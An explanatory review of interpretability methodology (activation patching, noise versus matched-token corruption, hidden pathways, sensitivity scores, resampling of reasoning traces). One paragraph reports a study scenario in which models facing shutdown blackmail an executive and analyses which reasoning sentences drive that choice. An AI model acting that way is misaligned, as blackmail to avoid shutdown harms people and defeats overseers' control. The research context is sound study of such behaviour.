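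*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing them can reveal the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It cannot reveal a component that recognises political leaders, or one that makes the answer a country, because these components do the same thing for each prompt.

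The experimenter can choose which features the two prompts share, and therefore which features cancel out in the comparison. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing it with "The Louvre is in" to study the landmark, or with an Italian translation to study the language of the prompt. To study which attribute the model recalls, they compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

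A poorly chosen replacement can make an experiment test a different ability from the one being studied. *Query Circuits* (2025) discusses an earlier benchmark that changed the option labels in multiple-choice questions from letters to numbers. Both versions contained the same question and facts, so the components identified mainly matched labels and had little to do with understanding the question or recalling the fact.

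Matched counterparts also take more work. They usually need as many tokens as the original, so that later words keep their positions, and someone has to check that the swap changes only what it should. Replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the capital, but it also changes the location, the language and every other association with the country. The swap counts as changing one fact only because the prompt concerns just the capital.

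### Minimal pairs and perplexity

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in only one or a few words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test whether models respond to the words that should matter. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token.

One prompt pair from Prins and colleagues uses the ambiguous sentence "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" and a clearer version with "who had" in place of "with". The correct prompt labels each sentence properly, and the incorrect prompt swaps the sentences. A model that recognises the ambiguity should assign higher surprisal to the incorrect prompt. Prins and colleagues compared the two prompts token by token to calculate how much of the difference came from "with" and "who had", which they call the pivotal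 tokens.

The experiments covered four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and five tasks. Pivotal tokens consistently contributed more than other tokens, but on average they never accounted for the whole difference. They explained at most half of it on two grammar tasks, but sometimes nearly all of it on the ambiguity task. The share they explained did not correlate with accuracy.

In a next-token model, a pivotal token also affects the predictions for everything after it, so the results do not necessarily support Prins and colleagues' conclusion that the models use cues other than the expected ones. "A green chair" may be more predictable after "who had" than after "with", and this difference would be attributed to "a green chair" even though the pivotal token caused it. In their control experiment, which used lists of nonsense words with one real word, the real word did explain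 most of the difference. But the predictability of nonsense words hardly depends on what precedes them, so the control does not rule out this explanation.

### Activation patching

Matched prompts are also the basis of activation patching, which takes three runs in its standard version:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its internal values.
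2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" in the patched run, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component of interest, or uses gradients to approximate the results. Components are usually attention heads (the attention units that run in parallel in each layer) or MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each position separately).

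A common score is the share of the original logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 5/8, or about 0.63. Like the matched prompts, the logit difference misses components that raise the logits of all cities by the same amount, because they leave the difference unchanged.

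The experimenter can also copy values from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour rather than sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can identify different components. Suppose component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks C. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone repairs C, but corrupting A alone has no effect.

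### Gaussian noise or matched tokens

The corrupted run can use either a matched prompt or noisy embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares these two methods, which are the most common. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key words for matched counterparts. The alternative adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The noisy vectors do not correspond to any token, so the model never saw anything like them in training.

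In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that models recall facts mostly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The first experiment by Zhang and Nanda tested this hypothesis with 145 pairs of factual prompts they had assembled, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and the same prompt about Don Shula. Both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, and each served as the clean prompt once. Zhang and Nanda ran the prompts on GPT-2 XL, which gave the correct answer an average probability of 49%, and restored the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

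The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely noticeable with matched tokens. When Zhang and Nanda varied the number of layers they restored together, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with matched tokens. Restoring one layer at a time gave only weak peaks with either method, so the strong concentration in the original result partly depends on restoring several layers at once.

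The second experiment used a task with a better-understood solution. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a group of components that together produce the answer. Some of its heads detect the repeated name. S-Inhibition heads pass this information on, and Name Mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover heads make the correct answer less likely.

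Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 such sentences, either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table labels each detected head by layer and head number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Score | Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
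|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Matched token | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Matched token | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Matched token | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

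The size of the disagreement depends on the score. With logit difference, the only disagreement is about head 3.0, which belongs to the known circuit. With the other two scores, noise misses heads 8.10 and 9.9 and makes head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10 helps.

The gap was wider on a task about dates. Given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 45, and the matched corruption replaces 45 with 01. Using logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected five helpful heads with matched tokens, four of which earlier studies had also found. With noise, they detected only two of those four, along with several other heads.

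### Why noise gives different results

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise removes information and also disrupts the model's normal operation, and they looked for signs of this disruption in the Name Mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After the matched swap, they behaved the same way with the two names' roles exchanged. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other.

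This split is weak evidence of disruption. If noise removes the information about which name is repeated, the model could reasonably divide attention between the two names even if nothing else were disrupted. Zhang and Nanda's follow-up test is more convincing. They restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads, which should steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after the matched swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 after noise, so something other than the missing information was still interfering.

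They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the results with noise are "illusory or overly inflated". One reason is that noise does not always produce the sharper peaks. When they tested GPT-J on addition and subtraction, matched numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Later, however, they say that noise could conceivably lead to illusory results.

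They recommend using matched tokens whenever possible and noise when no suitable counterpart exists. The experiments support this for locating components, but they do not show that the smaller peak in GPT-2 XL is the correct one. Matched prompts about two sportsmen cancel out everything the model does for both, while noise can remove the information that the subject is a sportsman at all. Some of the extra effect under noise could therefore come from components that detect the kind of subject, and the comparison does not separate this from disruption. The results also do not apply directly to random tokens, which, unlike noise, are real vocabulary entries.

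### Which token to corrupt

Which word is replaced can matter as much as what replaces it. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed two of the three Name Mover heads. When they instead kept that word and replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers using logit difference, but none of the S-Inhibition heads.

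Changing the second "John" to "Mary" in "John and Mary … John" keeps the same two names at the start of the sentence but changes which one is repeated, so it highlights heads that carry information about which name is repeated. Changing the names at the start highlights heads that copy them. Even a small variation in the prompt can separate two properties. "John and Mary … Mary" changes both the correct name and its position, while "Mary and John … Mary" changes the correct name but leaves it in second place, so comparing the latter with the original cannot show where the model tracks position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploring a model and broad ones for checking a finished hypothesis.

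The broadest variant replaces all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol". The sentence is still ordinary English, but it no longer contains the original answer or the repeated name that the task depends on. Zhang and Nanda found that "Mary" then had a probability of only 0.0005. A head that suppresses "Mary" can't lower that probability much further, so scoring by probability detected neither Negative Name Mover, while scoring by logit difference detected both. Head 11.10 is missing from one row of the table for the same reason. After the matched swap, "Mary" had a probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03.

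Changing the sentence around the names can also change the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activated different circuits in an experiment with 1,000 prompts for the same task, and suggests that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible. A patching result therefore applies to the kind of prompt the experimenter used.

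*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), however, offers some evidence that different replacements can lead to the same account of what a model does. It studies ESM-3, a protein model that reads amino acids instead of words, and compares four ways of corrupting repeated sequences, including masks, shuffling and substitution by biochemically similar amino acids. The choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. Proteins have no grammar in the ordinary sense, so this may not hold for text.

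### Natural prompts with unnatural internal states

Patching between two matched prompts mixes their computations, and the combination may be one that no ordinary prompt produces. For example, one component behaves as if the prompt named the Eiffel Tower while the rest of the model processes the Colosseum. This is a possible objection to Zhang and Nanda's argument that matched prompts avoid the out-of-distribution problem because both prompts are ordinary.

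In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this point. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, and all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. If an experimenter combines the first number of $(r, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the axes.

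They also measured the problem in three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two kinds of prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the state from a small number of features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction in the state carries a certain variable and swaps only that part. All three produced states that differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural states differed from each other. Zhang and Nanda instead copied a component's whole output, so these measurements do not show how large the problem is in their experiments.

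Grant and colleagues consider only some unnatural states a problem. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a change $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the rest of the model receives the same input as it would without $v$. They call such a divergence harmless, at least for claims about what the later layers compute. They call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

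They illustrate this with a tiny network that chooses between classes A and B. It answers A if the sum of its three units is above zero. The third unit outputs $\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, and the table shows how it responds.

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | Third unit |
|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
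| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| First B after patching | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

Adding the average difference between A and B to the first B state changes the network's answer to A. But the other two units output zero, so the change comes entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a theory about how the network recognises A, but it doesn't show how the network does so on natural inputs.

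A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours C. The patched state gives the expected answer, A, when the context value is below 0.75, but gives C when it is above 0.75, although natural inputs never lead to C when the value is below 1. Researchers who test the patch in only a few contexts could easily miss this.

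One proposal adds a penalty to distributed alignment search (DAS) to keep patched states close to natural ones. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the distance between the distributions of patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy, and the learned directions transferred better to classes outside the training set. A smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

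### Detecting the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested whether anyone can distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. In an ordinary model nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so they added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. In one task, the models had to predict "is" or "are" after a subject such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

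They then ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations and compared the outcome of each when the added pathways were on and when they were off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The obvious detector measures how far a patched state is from the nearest natural state. Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, restricts each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. A variant first moves the later layers' activity towards natural combinations of values.

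Some of the added pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, while others kept every neuron within its range but produced an unusual combination of values. The table gives the range of average scores over models and tasks.

| Detector | Neurons outside their range (four models) | Only the combination unusual (three larger models) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
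| Limiting each neuron to its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Restoring natural combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 |

Distance was often a worse detector than guessing, which means wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can turn a small, ordinary-looking change into a different answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. The high scores in the middle column warrant some caution because limiting neurons to their natural range is close to switching off the pathways that Liu and Chen added. They regard the right-hand column as the real test, and no detector worked reliably for every model and task in that column.

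These results weaken the common safety check of comparing patched states with the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that patched states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original states and lengths within about 10% of the originals'. That rules out gross damage but, on Liu and Chen's evidence, not a hidden pathway. A stronger argument in the Gemma 3 paper is that patching moved the states by similar amounts at every position tested but affected the model's stated confidence at only one, so general disruption is unlikely to be the cause.

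Methods that search for an effective patch were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to below 5% in GPT-2, the only model on which Liu and Chen tried it.

Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. When they copied the whole internal state at one position from a matched prompt, none of the successes relied on neurons outside their natural range in any of the 11 combinations of model and task. For the other standard methods, the share was at most 0.8%. The exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen cannot confirm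 that those successes used the wrong mechanism.

This is fairly encouraging for simple patching with matched prompts. But when the added pathways kept every neuron within its range, the same test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism. If natural hidden pathways also keep neurons within their ranges, the test would almost always miss them.

### Patching one component at a time

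Even a patch that uses the right mechanism shows a component's effect only for a particular state of the other components. For example, patching a Name Mover head might change the logit difference by 0.5, but by a different amount if the experimenter had also altered an earlier S-Inhibition head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* why patching one head at a time may not reveal this dependence.

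Let $a$ summarise the output of the earlier head and $b$ that of the later one. If the experimenter patches only the earlier head, the later one recomputes its output, and in the simplest case the two values stay on a line $b = ma + c$. If the experimenter patches only the later head, $a$ stays at its clean value $a_0$. The term

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in both cases. Two theories that differ only by a multiple of this term predict the same result for every single patch, but different results when both heads change.

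The number of such blind spots grows with the number of heads. If a theory can be any polynomial of degree three or less in the heads' outputs, it has 10 adjustable coefficients for two heads. Single patches through these simple connections determine at most 7 independent combinations of those coefficients. For five heads, there are 56 coefficients and the patches determine 16 independent combinations, which leaves 71.4% of the degrees of freedom unconstrained.

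Real models are not exactly linear in this way, so single patches provide some evidence about these interactions. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, predicting an interaction between two components from the connection between them. In 171 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together as when they used single patches. This ratio compares how well the experiments could detect an interaction and does not establish that the interaction exists.

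To check whether one does, they compare the later head's effect with the earlier head changed and unchanged. If $y$ is the logit difference and a prime marks a patched value, the quantity is

$$[y(a', b') - y(a', b_0)] - [y(a_0, b') - y(a_0, b_0)]$$

The change is zero if the effect of the later head stays the same. For an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover head in GPT-2 small, the change was 2.62% of the effect's typical size in the median run. A preregistered repetition with 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

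## Repeated sampling and stability

If an experimenter replaces "France" with one random token, the measured effect on "Paris" could be 0.88, 0.80 or 0.60, depending on the token. The usual remedy is to repeat the random replacement and average the results, as Zhao and Shan did with three runs of ReAGent. Averaging makes the result more stable but does not ensure that it measures the intended effect.

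### Sources of variation

Results vary partly because the substitute varies. Methods that replace several tokens at once add more variation, because the effect of replacing one token can depend on which others are also replaced. Suppose that, given "France is in Europe. The capital of France is", a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 if at least one mention of France remains and 0.14 if both are replaced. If the method replaces the second mention with probability 0.3, replacing the first has no effect in 70% of trials and lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.76 in the rest, an average drop of about 0.23.

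Text generation is another source of variation. An experimenter who can read P(Paris) directly from the model gets nearly the same number every time. But many commercial models return only text and sample each token according to its probability, so the experimenter has to estimate P(Paris) from the share of responses that are "Paris". If the true value is 0.90, a sample of ten responses will be all "Paris" about a third of the time.

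### The standard error

With $K$ independent draws $t_1, \dots, t_K$ from the replacement distribution $q$, the estimated perturbation effect is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{i \leftarrow t_k})$$

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores after replacement, the standard error of the estimate is $s/\sqrt{K}$.

Suppose the three random tokens in the running example are a sample from the whole vocabulary. Their scores of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 have a standard deviation of 0.144, so the effect of 0.76 has a standard error of 0.083. With three draws, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.12, which extends past the largest possible effect of 0.90. Thirty draws with the same mean and spread would reduce the standard error to 0.026 and narrow the interval to between 0.71 and 0.81.

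If the experimenter has to estimate each score from $m$ generated responses, the variance of the average score after replacement is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between substitutes and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of a single response. In the running example these are about 0.021 and 0.107. The table shows three ways to spend 100 responses.

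| Substitutes | Responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.036 |

A new substitute is therefore more useful than another response to an old one. (The original prompt also needs its own responses, and their error adds to the total.) Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found the same pattern when they asked language models to role-play shoppers. For nearly every model, they detected a preference more often with 20 wordings of a message and 5 responses to each than with 5 wordings and 20 responses to each.

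### Variance and bias

More draws cannot correct a badly chosen replacement distribution:

1. As $K$ grows, the estimate approaches $\Delta_i(q)$, the average effect under $q$.
2. $\Delta_i(q)$ depends only on the model, the prompt and $q$, so the number of draws does not change it.
3. If $q$ often produces unnatural inputs, $\Delta_i(q)$ includes the model's reaction to them.
4. An experimenter who wants only the effect of losing the original token is then estimating the wrong quantity, and more draws estimate that wrong quantity more precisely.

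If $\Delta^*$ is the effect the experimenter wants, the expected squared error is

$$\left(\Delta_i(q) - \Delta^*\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score under $q$. Only the second term shrinks with more draws.

Suppose again that disturbance accounts for 0.10 of the 0.76 for "France", so the wanted effect is 0.66. The typical error (the square root of the formula above) is 0.130 with three draws, 0.103 with thirty and 0.100 with three thousand. The confidence interval from three draws contains 0.66, but the one from thirty draws does not, because the extra draws narrow the interval around an estimate that still includes the disturbance.

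The same limit applies to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains software engineering agents by comparing their actions with replayed alternatives. When the researchers added noise to the replays, averaging two alternatives instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the pass rate. That noise was roughly symmetric. According to the paper, averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift.

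Some biases do shrink with more draws. If a score uses the logarithm of an average probability, as the probabilistic attribution score does, sampling noise makes that logarithm too low on average. In the running example, this would inflate the score by roughly 0.18 with three draws and 0.02 with thirty. This bias comes from the small sample, not from the choice of substitutes.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

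Suppose a classifier gives "a fine film" a 0.60 probability of being positive. Half the substitutes for "fine" are words like "superb", which raise the probability to 0.95, and half are words like "dull", which lower it to 0.25. The average after replacement is 0.60, so the perturbation effect is zero, even though every substitute changes the output by 0.35.

The standard error would not show this, because it approaches zero as the number of draws grows, while the standard deviation stays at about 0.35. Experimenters should report the standard deviation as well or, preferably, plot the individual scores, because two opposite groups of scores can have the same standard deviation as an even spread.

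In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Using a regression, they estimated that a swap to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 and that a swap to male raises them by the same amount. Half the biographies were male and half were female, so these shifts would cancel to zero in a plain average.

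### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method for models that return only text. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) scores each word in a prompt as follows:

1. Choose several close substitutes for the word and make one altered prompt with each.
2. Generate a set of responses to the original prompt and another to each altered prompt. The sample code generates 40 per prompt.
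3. Use a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, so that responses with similar meanings are close together.
4. Measure the energy distance between the original responses and each altered set.
5. Calculate a p-value for each distance.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over the substitutes, and over all positions where the word occurs.

Responses differ even when the prompt stays the same. DBSA therefore uses the similarities between pairs of original responses as a null distribution, which shows how much variation to expect without any change to the prompt. It compares them with the similarities between original and altered responses. The energy distance summarises the comparison:

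$$E = 2A - B - C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between an original response and an altered one, $B$ is the average distance between two original responses, and $C$ is the average distance between two altered ones. If the swap changes nothing, the three averages are about equal and $E$ is close to zero.

For example, suppose every response is either "Paris" or "Rome", and the two are a distance of 1 apart. If the probability of "Paris" changes from $p$ to $p'$, the energy distance is $2(p - p')^2$. Replacing "France" with "Gaul" gives 0.18, and replacing it with "Italy" gives 1.58. The second distance is nearly nine times the first, although the perturbation effect is only about three times as large. The energy distance also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a word supported an answer or counted against it.

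The p-value comes from a permutation test. DBSA pools the 80 responses, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 40 and recalculates the distance. It repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one.

The sample code counts each response's zero distance from itself in $B$ and $C$. As a result, with 40 responses per set, a swap that changes nothing scores an average of one twentieth of the typical distance between two responses. This excess shrinks as more responses are generated, and it does not affect the p-values because the shuffled distances contain it too.

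The choice of substitutes is a bigger problem. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the word, as that size approaches zero. A word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so the method uses nearest neighbours, which in these experiments were synonyms suggested by GPT-4. The list for "his" contains "their", "its" and "her", and the list for a full stop contains a comma, an exclamation mark and an empty replacement. These swaps differ greatly in size, but the algorithm never divides by their size. A word can therefore score highly just because it has no close synonym.

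### How stable are the DBSA scores?

To test the effect of sample size, Rauba and colleagues ranked the words in three prompts by their scores and compared the rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rank correlation fluctuated when they used few responses and stabilized as they added more. This supports using larger samples, but only indirectly, because a stable correlation between two models does not show that either model would produce the same ranking in a second run. Running the whole analysis twice on one model would test that directly.

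The main text also refers readers to Appendix C for results on the number of neighbours, but that appendix compares only distance functions, which ranked the same words as important, so the effect of the number of neighbours remains open. Unlike adding responses, which only makes the measurement more precise, adding neighbours also changes $q$, and therefore what the score measures, because the added synonyms are usually further from the original word.

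Different models gave very different rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, also the median across the 21 pairs of models. The values ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the highest was between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image prompts. Rauba and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between the models, but noise could also explain much of it. If two runs on the same model had a correlation of 0.3, two models with identical underlying sensitivities would also show a correlation of about 0.3. Repeated runs are needed to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

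In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable. This conclusion is weak because they average the p-values. If three independent substitutes have no effect, their average p-value falls below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Such a strict test will miss many real effects. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.43, which is not significant even though one substitute clearly had an effect.

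The paper lists four main prompts, which concern a contract, a patient, an insider-trading case and a faulty product. It has no known correct scores for comparison and does not test other attribution methods on the same prompts. These examples show that the method runs and produces readable highlights, but not that the model relies on the highlighted words.

### Comparing with other edits

A permutation test against repeated runs can show that a swap changed the responses, but not that the model is especially sensitive to the word, because almost any edit might have changed them as much.

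Yang and colleagues edited descriptions of patients and asked two Llama models yes-or-no questions about their care. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In 12 of those 14, it did not significantly exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. On a separate set of 919 medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time.

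Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can be too strict, since a paraphrase may slightly alter the meaning. Two edits can also change answers equally often but in different directions. A gender swap that always pushes answers the same way is a bias, unlike a paraphrase that pushes them either way at random. Still, the results are a good reason to compare a token's score with the effect of a harmless edit as well as with repeated runs.

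### Resampling steps in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured the importance of each sentence in this chain by letting the model replace it. They cut the text just before the sentence, generated 100 new continuations and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence.

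This is a form of infill in which the model under study supplies the substitutes, so it often writes much the same sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning, as measured by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. This filter can leave a small sample, and they warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations remain. If half the answers are correct, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.05 with 100 continuations and 0.16 with ten.

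The study covered 20 traces from ten mathematics problems. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its expected accuracy fell while it pursued the wrong answer, 20, and rose sharply when it began converting the number to decimal in sentence 13. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

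A model can also bring back a deleted idea several sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resamples repeatedly until the idea no longer returns, then measures its effect only in traces without it. The paper applies this method to a scenario in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. In four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while planning sentences had more effect. Traces in which an idea never returns may also differ from the others in other ways, so selecting them could introduce a new bias.

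Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones that expressed the same kind of thought, such as doubt or an ethical concern. The handwritten sentences had effects close to zero, while some resampled ones eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the nearby text, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. Unnatural replacements can therefore understate an effect as well as exaggerate it. Here the model often ignored or overwrote them. Averaging over more handwritten sentences would only have confirmed the low estimate.

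For a study of job applications, they allocated their samples differently. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. This gives a poor estimate for any single sentence but a good one for a type of sentence.

### Replay noise

Experimenters usually resample from the middle of a response by giving the model the transcript so far as a new prompt. This should restore the internal state the model had when it wrote the text, but the processor may add numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences. When the choice between two tokens is close, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the continuations then diverge.

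*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this matters, using tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems where the model had nearly chosen a different token, the runner-up. The effect of a token was the share of correct answers in $K$ continuations with that token, minus the share with the runner-up. Matteson estimated each effect three times with the same random seeds. Two of the estimates used continuations generated from the model's saved internal state, and the other used continuations generated after feeding the transcript back in. The table shows how often the sign of an estimate (positive, negative or zero) differed from the sign of the first, excluding tokens for which all three estimates were zero.

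| Model | $K$ | Re-entered transcript | Second resumed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% |

Most disagreements were between zero and a non-zero value, and complete reversals never exceeded 6.2%. When Matteson switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how it batches requests, all three estimates agreed for each of the 395 tokens tested.

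The average change from re-entering the transcript was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so replay noise seems to add variance rather than bias, and an average over many tokens is fairly safe. Selecting individual tokens is riskier. Matteson selected tokens with an effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, and measured overlap as the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. With $K = 4$, re-entering the transcript gave an overlap of 0.68 with the original selection, compared with 0.84 for the second resumed run. With $K = 16$, the overlaps were 0.90 and 0.96.

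Part of the agreement between the resumed runs comes from using the same seeds. An experimenter who draws new seeds each time would see much of this variation anyway, and the standard error would mostly include it. Replay noise is a greater problem for someone who fixes the seeds and expects identical results. The rates also apply only to close choices, on one dataset and one inference engine. Matteson recommends repeating the whole estimate at least once to measure the background level of disagreement.

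### Choosing the number of draws

A short pilot gives an estimate of $s$, and the number of draws for a target standard error is then

$$K = \left(\frac{s}{\text{target}}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.144$, a standard error of 0.02 requires 52 draws and one of 0.01 requires 208. Three draws are too few for the pilot. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.08 to 0.91 after three draws and 0.11 to 0.21 after twenty. If $q$ allows only a few substitutes, such as a short list of countries, the experimenter can run them all and avoid sampling error.

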